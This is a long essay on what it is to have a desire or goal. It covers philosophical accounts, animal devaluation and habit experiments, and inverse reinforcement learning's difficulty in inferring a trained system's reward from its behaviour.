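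Döring and Eker deny that Wendy has a desire. They say she has only a *wish*, because people cannot desire something they think they can do nothing to help bring about. This saves the definition, but perhaps only by giving up what we ordinarily mean by "desire". Milligan mentions bereavement, in which people want someone back while knowing that they can do nothing about it. We can call this a wish, but it is hard to believe that it is a different sort of state from wanting someone to come home from a journey.

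The example is even harder for an interpretationist to explain. A Weather Watcher that loves snow behaves exactly like one that hates it, and both behave like a rock, so the interpretationist has no behavior to interpret.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. Block thought the machine would have no intelligence, however sensible its replies.

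We can adapt his example to desire by imagining a robot controlled by an enormous table that lists, for every series of sights and sounds it might receive in a day, the movement Anna would make next. The robot takes an umbrella when rain is forecast, leaves it behind otherwise, and does whatever Anna would do if her colleague phoned in sick. If the robot still wants nothing, then behaving the right way in every situation is not enough for desire, and dispositionalists and interpretationists are wrong to think that inner structure doesn't matter.

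One reply is that nobody could build such a thing. With a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

possible strings of twenty words. If only one in a billion of them made sense, that would still leave 10⁵¹, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So if something really does behave like Anna in a great many situations, we can be confident that it isn't using a look-up table. But Stalnaker's definitions are about what a desire *is*, and it seems possible for something to pass them without wanting anything, even if there isn't enough matter to make one.

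A better reply is that the robot lacks some of Anna's dispositions. Many dispositionalists count dispositions to move from one mental state to another as well as dispositions to behave. When Anna hears that it will stay dry, she changes her mind about the umbrella, her shoes and where to have lunch, because one belief affects all three decisions. The robot has a separate entry for each decision, so an engineer could change what it does about the umbrella without affecting the other two.

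This does seem to be what the robot lacks. But anyone who gives this reply has accepted that inner organisation matters. An interpretationist could accept it too, by adding a condition that a system must meet before being interpretable is enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that William Child calls such views "supplemented" interpretationism. The condition requires a shared state that influences many different actions, which is less demanding than representationalism because the state need not stand for the goal.

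### Accounts that require feeling

Strawson concluded from his example that wanting has more to do with feeling than with acting. According to the *hedonic theory* of desire, someone desires P if she is disposed to be pleased when P seems true and displeased when P seems false. On this theory, a Weather Watcher that enjoys sunshine can want the sun to come out, but Radioman does not want the radio on, because he gets no pleasure from its playing.

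Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that a disposition to act is not the core of wanting, but complains that Strawson gives little argument for tying wanting to pleasure instead. Döring and Eker observe that a person can strongly want to go to a close relative's funeral without being disposed to take any pleasure in being there. She may be relieved that she got there in time, and they think a disposition to feel relief is a more plausible requirement for wanting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think someone could conceivably want to do her duty and get no pleasure from doing it.

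Pleasure can also occur without much sign of wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire cites evidence that rats still enjoy tastes after losing the brain system that releases dopamine. They make the usual pleased faces when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, but they will starve with food beside them. If their faces are a good guide to pleasure, the hedonic theory seems to imply that they want the sugar, though they do nothing to get it. A defender could reply that they do want it and have lost only the ability to act on that desire. That would make them rather like Weather Watchers, but the reply is less convincing for an animal that can still move.

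The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives feeling a smaller role in his account of belief. On his account, dispositions to act, to think and to feel all count towards having a belief. If Anna believes that her umbrella is in the hall, she is disposed to look for it there, to conclude that she need not buy another, and to feel surprised if it is missing. Someone who has only some of these dispositions is a borderline case. A robot without any conscious experience that looked in the hall and drew the right conclusions would therefore be a borderline case of believing that the umbrella is there.

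This seems more sensible than insisting on one essential feeling, though it leaves open why feelings should count at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that his account explains more than one that leaves out conscious experience. They also suggest that if we met an advanced alien species, we could know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. We could certainly predict much of what the aliens did, but Strawson would dispute that we knew they had desires.

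McDougall was stricter than Schwitzgebel, since he thought that striving always involves a felt impulse. But he would not have accepted the hedonic theory either, because that impulse is a craving rather than a disposition to be pleased. If every silent radio gives Radioman an uneasy urge to turn it on, he has an impulse and knows what it is an impulse to do. In McDougall's sense, he then has a desire to turn on radios, even if he dislikes hearing them.

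## Goals as internal representations

If a driver changes the destination entry in a route planner from Leeds to York, the planner selects different turns for the rest of the journey, including turns on roads it has never used. An engineer can explain all of those turns by citing the entry and what it represents.

Representationalists think that having a goal is, roughly, being in an internal state that stands for what is wanted. When a woman wants tea, this state stands for her having tea. Representationalists agree that she tends to do things that would get her some, but they regard this tendency as an effect of the wanting.

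The state must also be capable of error. For a desire, this means that it can stand for something that will never exist. Given its direction of fit, a desire for tea is not mistaken just because the tea isn't ready. Representationalists can therefore account for the people who tried to square the circle, since those people could represent the construction without anything corresponding to it. A person can also be wrong about her goal in a more ordinary way, as when she orders a dish she remembers enjoying and finds that she was thinking of a different one.

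Finally, the state must cause the behaviour *because of* what it stands for. The American philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that a singer's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't help to break it. If wanting tea is a brain state, its electrical and chemical properties move the muscles, and it is not obvious why its meaning should matter any more than the meaning of the singer's word.

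### Fodor's sentences and Dretske's signals

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar. On this view, to want tea is to have a sentence of this code, meaning roughly "I have tea", stored in a way that leads you to try to make it true. To believe you have tea is to have the same sentence stored in a way that leads you to rely on it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take two conditions from Fodor: internal states must help cause the system's behaviour, and reasoning with them must follow the patterns of everyday psychology.

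Fodor answered the problem of the singer by pointing to computers. A pocket calculator responds only to the physical form of its symbols, but it gets sums right because its makers designed those forms to interact in a way that matches what the symbols mean. Fodor also observed that anyone who can want the dog to chase the cat can want the cat to chase the dog, which is easy to explain if the two desires contain the same parts in a different order. This is a good argument about people, but nobody has shown that a wasp's desires can be recombined in this way.

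Dretske started from information instead. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he held in 1981 that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. This leaves no room for error, so he added that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period. Suppose that while a rat is learning, a certain state of its brain occurs only when a lamp is on. Later, sunlight reflected off the lamp produces the same state. The state still represents the lamp as being on, and now it is wrong. (Critics objected that nobody can say exactly when learning ends.)

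In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that, through learning, what an internal state means can help explain behavior. If a rat is rewarded for pressing a lever only when a lamp is on, training will connect the internal state that indicates the lamp is on to lever pressing. The connection forms because the state indicates this, so what the state indicated helps explain why the rat's brain is now wired as it is. Dretske treated a basic desire as a state that makes a certain result rewarding. Thirst is a desire for water because, while it lasts, getting water makes the rat more likely to repeat whatever it did to get it.

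That seems plausible for thirst but strange for the desire to see Halley's Comet once before dying, since seeing it could hardly train a person to do anything again. Dretske said such desires derive from more basic ones with the help of beliefs.

### The queen that came out early

In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no rule or sentence to that effect, although it explicitly represented many other things.

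Dennett did not describe the code, but a simple scoring rule could produce this behavior. Suppose a program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can move to. After each side has advanced the pawn in front of its king by two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares. From the right-hand edge of the board, it could move to 13. Bringing a knight out to its usual square only increases its available moves from 3 to 5. The program will therefore tend to bring out its queen, though the programmer wrote no rule for doing so.

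Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires a system to represent explicitly only what it computes with. The chess program has to represent the positions it compares, but the rules for comparing them can be built into the way it works without being represented. "Get the queen out early" is never a step in its calculations, so on Fodor's view the program never has that thought.

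This reply is consistent, and in this case there is a further reason to accept it. The designer's description works in ordinary games, but it would fail in an unusual position where the queen had more freedom on her starting square. My imagined program would leave her there, while something that really wanted its queen out would bring her out anyway. In Larry Wright's terms, the program moves its queen out because this gives the pieces more squares, not because it gets the queen out.

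Many descriptions of people may be like the designer's. A manager who keeps hiring people from his old university might be aiming to do so. Or he might never think about where applicants studied, and just like those who talk the way he does. His colleagues could predict his next hire equally well either way.

### States that describe and direct at once

Fodor's picture separates beliefs from desires. In her 1995 paper "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations", the American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that many simpler representations both describe the world, as beliefs do, and direct action, as desires do. She named them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle books that has a head at each end.

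Her example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call both describes the situation (there is food here) and directs the chicks to come and eat. It brings a chick to its mother without the chick having to learn from the call that there is food, remember that it wants food, and work out that it should go to her. The call can also be wrong, as when the hen has mistaken a bead for food.

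An internal state can work in the same way. When something small and dark moves past a frog, a state of its visual system triggers a snap of the tongue in that direction. We could translate the state as "there's a fly there" or as "snap there", and there is no reason to prefer either. It stands for something, it can be mistaken, and it helps to produce the behaviour, so it meets the definition of a representation. The state directs an *action*, snapping in a certain place, but it doesn't obviously direct a result such as being fed. Millikan explains what a state represents partly by its biological function, so she could count being fed as part of what this state represents. But a function can differ from a goal, as it did for the terrier whose barking helped the rabbit.

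Millikan thought that some human states also inform and direct at the same time. If Anna intends to go to Leeds on Friday, her intention directs her to buy a ticket. It also informs her that she will be away, so she doesn't book the dentist for that day. But Anna also has beliefs that are separate from her desires. Her belief that there is a café at the station could help her get coffee, meet a friend or avoid someone who works there. A creature with separate beliefs and desires has to be able to combine them, and it can act sensibly when only one of them changes.

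### Explicit, implicit and absent

A system represents its goal *explicitly* if it has a distinct state that stands for the goal and uses that state to select actions, as the route planner does. It represents a goal *implicitly* if no state stands for the goal, but the system represents other things and uses them in a way that tends towards the goal. The chess program represents the goal of bringing out its queen only implicitly.

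In other cases, there is no representation of the goal. Woodlice walk quickly in dry air and slow down or stop in damp air, so they gather under logs. Even if a stone is in the way, they will probably end up somewhere damp. But a woodlouse only has to respond to how dry the air is now, and nothing inside it represents the damp place where it will stop.

The two goals differ in how an engineer would change them. In the route planner, she would change one entry. To stop the chess program from bringing its queen out early, she could give less weight to free squares, but the program would then also use its rooks and bishops differently. The distinction is not sharp. A thermostat's dial setting arguably stands for twenty degrees, and turning the dial changes what the thermostat does, but the thermostat can use the setting in only one way.

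### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

Psychologists can't find a rat's goal by looking inside the rat, so they have to change something and watch what it does. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed explaining an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if the action meets two criteria. The *belief criterion* requires that the action depend on a belief that it brings about a certain outcome. If the action stops bringing about the outcome, and the animal has a chance to learn this, the animal should stop doing it. The *desire criterion* requires that the action depend on wanting the outcome. If the outcome becomes worthless to the animal, the animal should also stop.

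Walking towards food can fail the first criterion, even though it seems to be acting on a belief and a desire. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they approached it. The chicks had to walk away from the food to get it, but they mostly kept chasing it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that the chicks still reached food often enough, about 30 per cent of the time, to go on believing that approaching it worked.

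Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied by describing a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. Experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died away because the signal no longer predicted food. Once the bird stopped pecking, the food came back, the signal predicted food again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials. It started pecking again just when it had the best evidence that *not* pecking brought food, which is hard to explain if it was acting on a belief about how to get fed.

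*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test called contingency degradation. Once a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter starts giving it the same food whether or not it presses, and the rat then presses less.

### Making the pellets unpleasant

The test for the desire criterion is outcome devaluation. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an early failure by Christopher Adams in 1980. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made the pellets unpleasant to them, but they pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Adams and Dickinson got a different result in 1981, in experiments with three stages:

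1. In training, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind free. They earned 50 pellets at one per press, and 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses.
2. The experimenters then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill, using injections of lithium chloride, after they ate the pellets they had been earning. Other rats became ill after eating the free pellets. After several pairings, the rats ate less of whichever kind had preceded the illness.
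3. In the test, the lever came back but produced no food, and the experimenters counted presses.

The rats that had learned to dislike their earned pellets pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free ones. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that we should expect this if the rats knew which pellets came from pressing. Both groups had learned to press and both had been ill, so a general loss of appetite would not explain the difference. Nor had pressing itself ever made a rat ill. The rats had learned on separate occasions that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are nasty, and they had to combine the two.

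A later experiment gives a more detailed picture. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, first for water and then in a single session for sugar solution. Eight rats had a lithium injection straight after that session. The other eight had it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. Until then, the groups had behaved much alike:

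| Group | First action, per minute | Second action, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Injection straight away | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Injection six hours later | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The next day, with no sugar available, the rats from the first group performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats had the injection straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Only the rats that tasted it again performed the first action less.

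Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action just before the food responds directly to the aversion, while an earlier action depends on the rat's memory of how good the food is, which the rat has to update by tasting it. If so, a rat can be wrong about its own goal and keep working for a drink that it will find disgusting. This supports the view that the goal is a representation, because a representation must be capable of error.

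Devaluation does not usually stop the pressing altogether. *Lecture 02* (Butterfill, 2022) uses this to argue that an action can depend on two processes at once, one that takes account of the outcome and one that does not. That fits the evidence, but a rat may also press a few times because it still finds the pellets slightly appealing, or because there is little else to do in the box.

### Two ways of storing what pays

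Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, offers a simple model of the difference. In one example, two systems can each either press a lever or rest. Resting is always worth 0.2, and each system does whatever it currently rates higher.

The first system stores a single number for pressing. After each press it updates the number by the rule

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

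If every press yields a pellet worth 1, the number gets closer and closer to 1, so let us say that it is 1.

The second system stores two numbers, the chance that a press produces a pellet and how much a pellet is worth. After the same training both are 1. It rates pressing by multiplying them:

1 × 1 = 1

Both systems therefore press. Now an experimenter feeds them pellets away from the lever and makes them ill, so that a pellet is worth −1. The second system changes what it has stored about pellets and works out that pressing is worth

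1 × (−1) = −1

This is less than 0.2, so it rests without pressing once. The first system has not pressed during this stage, so its number has not changed. It still rates pressing at 1, so it presses. Because no pellets arrive in the test, each press reduces the number by a tenth, to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. After sixteen presses the number is about 0.19, and the system stops.

It would have stopped after sixteen presses even if the pellets had still been good. The second system would too, if it updated the chance of a pellet by the same rule. The number of presses in the test would be:

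| What the system stores | Pellets still good | Pellets made unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| The value of pressing | 16 | 16 |
| What pressing produces, and what that is worth | 16 | 0 |

The model also explains why experimenters test without food. If the lever delivered the unpleasant pellets, the first system would receive −1 after each press and stop after five presses. It would seem to represent what pressing produces, when it had only learned from those results to stop pressing. Nelson reports this pattern in Adams's 1980 rats, which pressed as much as the others until the pellets came back and then pressed less.

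Engineers call the first kind of system *model-free* and the second *model-based*. A model-free system does represent something, since its number tracks how rewarding pressing has been. But the number would be the same if pressing had produced water of equal value, so it does not represent pellets.

### How practice makes a habit

Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* in a narrow sense if it depends on both the expected outcome and its current worth. They call it a *habit* if the situation sets it off regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Adams reported in 1982 that practice can turn the first into the second. Nelson describes three of his experiments, which together used seven training schedules:

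| Training | Presses, roughly | Pellets earned | Pressed less after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pellet per press | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| One pellet per press | 500 | 500 | No |
| 50 at one per press, then 50 at one per nine, over two days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| The same, over ten days | 500 | 100 | No |
| 50 at one per press, then 50 at one per ten | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| 50 at one per press, then 450 at one per ten | 4,550 | 500 | No |
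| 50 at one per press, nine sessions of free pellets, then 50 at one per ten | 550 | 100 | No |

Repetition alone cannot explain these results. Rats that pressed 500 times formed a habit when they earned 500 pellets, but not when they earned 100 in two days. Rats that pressed about 550 times for 100 pellets remained goal-directed unless they also received many free pellets during training. Perhaps the free pellets weakened the connection between pressing and food.

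The reward schedule also affects whether rats respond to devaluation. On a *ratio* schedule, a rat that presses faster gets more food. On an *interval* schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after a delay, so pressing faster gains little. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues found that rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less after devaluation and rats trained on interval schedules did not, even when the groups were matched for how often a press produced food. Nelson proposes that habits form once the relation between pressing and food becomes predictable. In his experiments, changing the schedule or the size of the reward made well-practised rats sensitive to the outcome again.

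Other researchers trained rats extensively without producing habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats briefly on one action and extensively on another for the same reward, and also taught them a third action for a different reward. Devaluing the shared reward reduced the briefly and extensively trained actions equally. Dickinson suggested that rats trained with several actions and rewards keep noticing which action brings which reward. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019) compared rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 20 days with rats that had practised for 60. Both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure, but devaluation affected the timing of their sequences differently.

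The effect is even harder to find in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, knew of only one experiment that had shown it. In it, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

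De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extended training and failed each time. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In one of the five experiments, 74 students could avoid a shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal when a signal appeared. One group practised with each signal twice, and the other group practised with each signal 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. The students who had practised more were no more likely to press the pedal for the disconnected wrist. Later, four laboratories ran a preregistered study together and also found no statistical evidence that more training made people's behaviour more habitual.

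It would be surprising if people didn't form habits. Butterfill mentions a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. Thirty-three trials, or even three days of training, probably don't build as strong a habit as years of going to the cinema. Unlike rats, people can also change what they do when told, for example, that an electrode is disconnected. The rat experiments still support a distinction between two kinds of control, but not a simple rule that an action loses its goal after enough repetition.

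### Cells that track progress

Devaluation shows that something in the rat links an action to its outcome, but not what form that link takes. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), in *A Cellular Basis for Mapping Behavioural Structure*, recorded from the medial frontal cortex of mice, near the front of the brain. The mice had to visit four places in a fixed order, collecting a reward at each, and then repeat the loop. The researchers kept changing the places but not the pattern. With experience, the mice learned the pattern, so in a new task they could go directly from the fourth place back to the first before they had ever been rewarded for doing so.

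Most of the cells in this region tracked how far the mouse had got towards its next goal. One cell might be most active at the start of each journey and another halfway through. A halfway cell fired halfway to any of the four places, on both long and short journeys.

This is good evidence that the brain tracks progress towards a goal, but it is not evidence that these cells represent a particular goal, because a halfway cell responds in much the same way whether the mouse is heading for the first place or the third. Similarly, a progress bar shows that a download is half finished but not what is downloading.

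Some of the cells came closer to representing a goal, because they fired at a fixed distance around the loop from a particular step, such as arriving at a certain place. The combined activity of many such cells contained the sequence of steps still to come. El-Gaby and colleagues found no separate explicit code for the mouse's progress through the whole loop, which seems to be implicit in the activity of these cells.

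A recording can show that neural activity carries information about where a mouse will go next. To show that the mouse uses this information as a goal, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the mouse goes somewhere else. It would also help to make one of the four rewards unpleasant, because a mouse could carry out a sequence of steps in the right order even if it no longer cared about the reward at the end.

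### What devaluation cannot settle

An animal can fail the test and still have the desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of an experimenter who makes hungry rats thirsty to see whether they change how hard they work for sugar solution. The rats do so only if they have already tasted both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that rats without this experience were not acting on a desire.

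Even when a rat acts from a real habit, it may still know the outcome of its action. Nelson reports that when Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated one part of the frontal cortex in highly trained rats, the rats became sensitive to the outcome again. Apparently they had known all along what the lever produced, but something had stopped this knowledge from affecting their behaviour. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that alternative tests in people consistently found knowledge of outcomes that could have controlled seemingly habitual behaviour.

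An animal can also pass the devaluation test without representing the outcome of its action. Experimenters often devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. A rat that has spent weeks pressing the lever both when hungry and when full may have learned a lower value for pressing when full. It would then press less after a large meal, even if it had stored nothing about the pellets. The test is therefore most informative when the animal has never before performed the action in the state in which it is tested.

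Passing a test also leaves open exactly what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse running through a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further tests can narrow this down. For example, if the mouse has had enough cheddar but still runs for brie, it wasn't after cheese in general. But each test can distinguish only between goals that somebody has thought of, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. That conclusion seems too strong, because we can know that a mouse has stopped working for cheddar even if we never learn how finely it distinguishes cheeses.

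The test also cannot show whether the animal feels anything. The model-based system in the example passes perfectly, even though it consists of two numbers and a multiplication. McDougall would have said that the system has no desire because it has no impulse.

The test doesn't refute the purely dispositional account. A rat that presses less once the pellets are nasty has a disposition that a rat with a habit lacks, and Stalnaker could say that this disposition is part of wanting pellets. A representationalist would reply that the rat has the disposition because it has stored what pressing produces. The two could agree about how every rat in Adams's experiments behaved and what happened in its brain, and still disagree about whether the stored information is the desire or only causes the disposition.

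## Inferring a trained system's objective from its behaviour

A psychologist who wants to know whether a rat is working for pellets has to make it ill and test it on another day. A researcher studying a trained network can copy it, put the copies in thousands of different situations and record every action. Even that much behaviour may not settle what the network's goal is.

Computer scientists study a precise version of this problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and training produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a description of the surroundings, and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) mentions several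 uses, such as building self-driving cars, since even a cooperative driver may find it hard to explain which trade-offs she is making. The difficulty, which Ng and Russell already recognised, is that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same policy.

### Three rewards for one robot

Imagine a delivery robot that can be in the hall, on the landing or in the kitchen. In the hall and on the landing it can stay or move to the next place, and its task ends when it enters the kitchen. The engineer intends it to reach the kitchen, so she gives it a reward of 1 for entering and 0 for everything else. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor*, γ, which is 0.9 here.

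From the landing, going on is worth 1, and waiting a step first is worth only 0.9. From the hall, going straight to the kitchen is worth 0.9, and waiting a step first is worth 0.81. The best policy is therefore to go on in both places. Suppose that we watch the robot and see it do exactly that. At least three reward functions fit what we have seen:

| Move | Intended reward | Zero reward | Reshaped reward |
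|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to landing | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Stay on the landing | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Landing to kitchen | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The zero reward fits because, if nothing is worth anything, going on is as good as any other policy. The reshaped reward looks as if it belongs to a robot that loves the landing and hates the kitchen. But on the landing such a robot loses 1 by going on, 1.1 by waiting a step and then going on, and 2 by staying for ever, so it goes on. From the hall, the whole journey is worth

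1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9

which is the same as under the intended reward, and waiting a step first again reduces it to 0.81.

The reshaped column comes from a technique called *reward shaping*. Choose any number Φ for each place, with 0 for the place where the task ends. Then change the reward for each move from a place s to a place s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 2 for the landing and 0 for the hall and the kitchen. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal, because the additions cancel along any route. The robot gains an extra 1.8 on reaching the landing and loses an extra 2 on leaving it one step later, which is also 1.8 after discounting.

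On the purely dispositional account, a robot with the reshaped reward seems to have the same goal as one with the intended reward, because the two would act alike however we rearranged the rooms. A representationalist could disagree if the robot stores these numbers and uses them to choose. Suppose an engineer changes the stored discount factor to 0.5. A robot that stores the intended reward still goes to the kitchen. One that stores the reshaped reward stops on the landing, because staying there for ever now gives it a total discounted reward of −0.4, while entering the kitchen gives it −1. So the two robots have different dispositions, but they act differently only when someone alters their internal workings.

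### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh distinguish the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that no experiment can. Every policy is optimal if all rewards are equal, so we can never rule out the zero reward. We also can't discover the rewards' scale or zero point, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change an agent's choices. They argue that neither of these limits matters much, which seems right.

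The rest of the ambiguity arises because we have not yet seen the agent in the right situation. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* along the way. We can find out by moving the walls. If *x* is then at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four, and the agent goes to *y*, we learn that it values *y* and roughly how much.

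They proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will can recover the whole reward function, apart from its units, to any accuracy. The procedure has two stages:

1. Let the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state is left, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent.

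If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One experiment can test many states at once, and each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For a hundred states and an error of 0.001, about two dozen experiments are enough.

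The theorem applies only when the agent acts optimally in every experiment and keeps the same reward function throughout. The experimenter must see the agent's whole policy and be able to make any action lead to any state. Each state must have one fixed reward, however the agent got there. The reshaped robot breaks this last condition, because being on the landing brings it 1.8 if it has just arrived and −0.2 if it has stayed. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the one about shaping.

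Amin and Singh acknowledge that experimenters usually can't change the environment so freely, so they also simulated one who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They proved that picking each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible takes only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to narrow down the reward function, and aims to apply the result to new tasks.

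A trained network meets some of these conditions better than a mouse does. Its weights stay the same from one experiment to the next, and it does not get tired or full. But it may not act optimally.

### Playing badly or trying to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without the assumption of optimality. They treat a policy π as the joint product of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy with whatever skill, laziness or bias the agent has:

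p(R) = π

If we know neither the planner p nor the reward function R, then any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would always turn that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem.

Take a chess program that plays a strong but imperfect game. All of these explanations imply exactly the same moves:

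| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, with certain weaknesses |
| Nothing | It makes these moves whatever it wants |
| To make exactly these moves | It does what is best for its aim at each moment |
| To avoid making exactly these moves | It does what is worst for its aim at each moment |
| To lose | It plans against its own aim, with the same weaknesses |

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. By this standard, the three explanations in the middle are among the simplest possible, because each is just a list of the moves with a line added. The last explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. Watching more games does not help us choose between the five explanations, because they all predict the same move in every position.

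Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly sensible planning, and that we cannot get these from behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and when he is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An assistant that acts on a person's behalf could serve her badly if it misjudges what she wants. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make it fall short of the best possible result by at least half the maximum possible shortfall.

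The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can express operations like adding a minus sign. The claim that the sensible explanation is *longer* than the silly ones is argued rather than proved, and it depends on human irrationality being complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how someone plans would have to include such details. The claim is plausible for people, but a chess program's weaknesses might be much easier to describe.

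A dispositionalist can reject the explanation that the program wants to lose, because the program is disposed to make moves that tend to win. Defining desire by such dispositions is in effect a very reasonable normative assumption, but it does not help with milder cases. If a language model writes code with a bug, perhaps it missed the bug, or perhaps it could have found it with a little more checking. On either explanation, the model has a sensible goal and plans fairly sensibly.

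### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Even if we know what a system wants and that it plans perfectly, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because we don't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much we can predict from its past behaviour. They assume that the system acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what. They also assume that these beliefs are right about the effects of each action in the conditions where the system was trained.

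Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, for five equally common kinds of patient. In training, A helps two of the five kinds and B helps three, so the AI prefers B. Two of the five kinds also have a certain level of blood pressure. Now suppose that hospitals want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree about everything in training and disagree about the new patients:

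| Patients | World model | Chance that A helps | Chance that B helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Either | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would prescribe B, and one with the second would prescribe A. We could not tell from an AI's behaviour in training which model it had.

Behaviour does narrow the possibilities a little. The second drug changes nothing for patients who already had that level of blood pressure, so the AI knows how they respond. About the rest it could believe anything. In the case least favourable to B, it believes that B would fail all of them and A would help them all. The advantage it sees in B is therefore at least

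P(level and helped, given B) + P(level and not helped, given A) − 1

In the example this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. A similar calculation shows that the advantage is at most 0.8. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, we cannot rule out either treatment.

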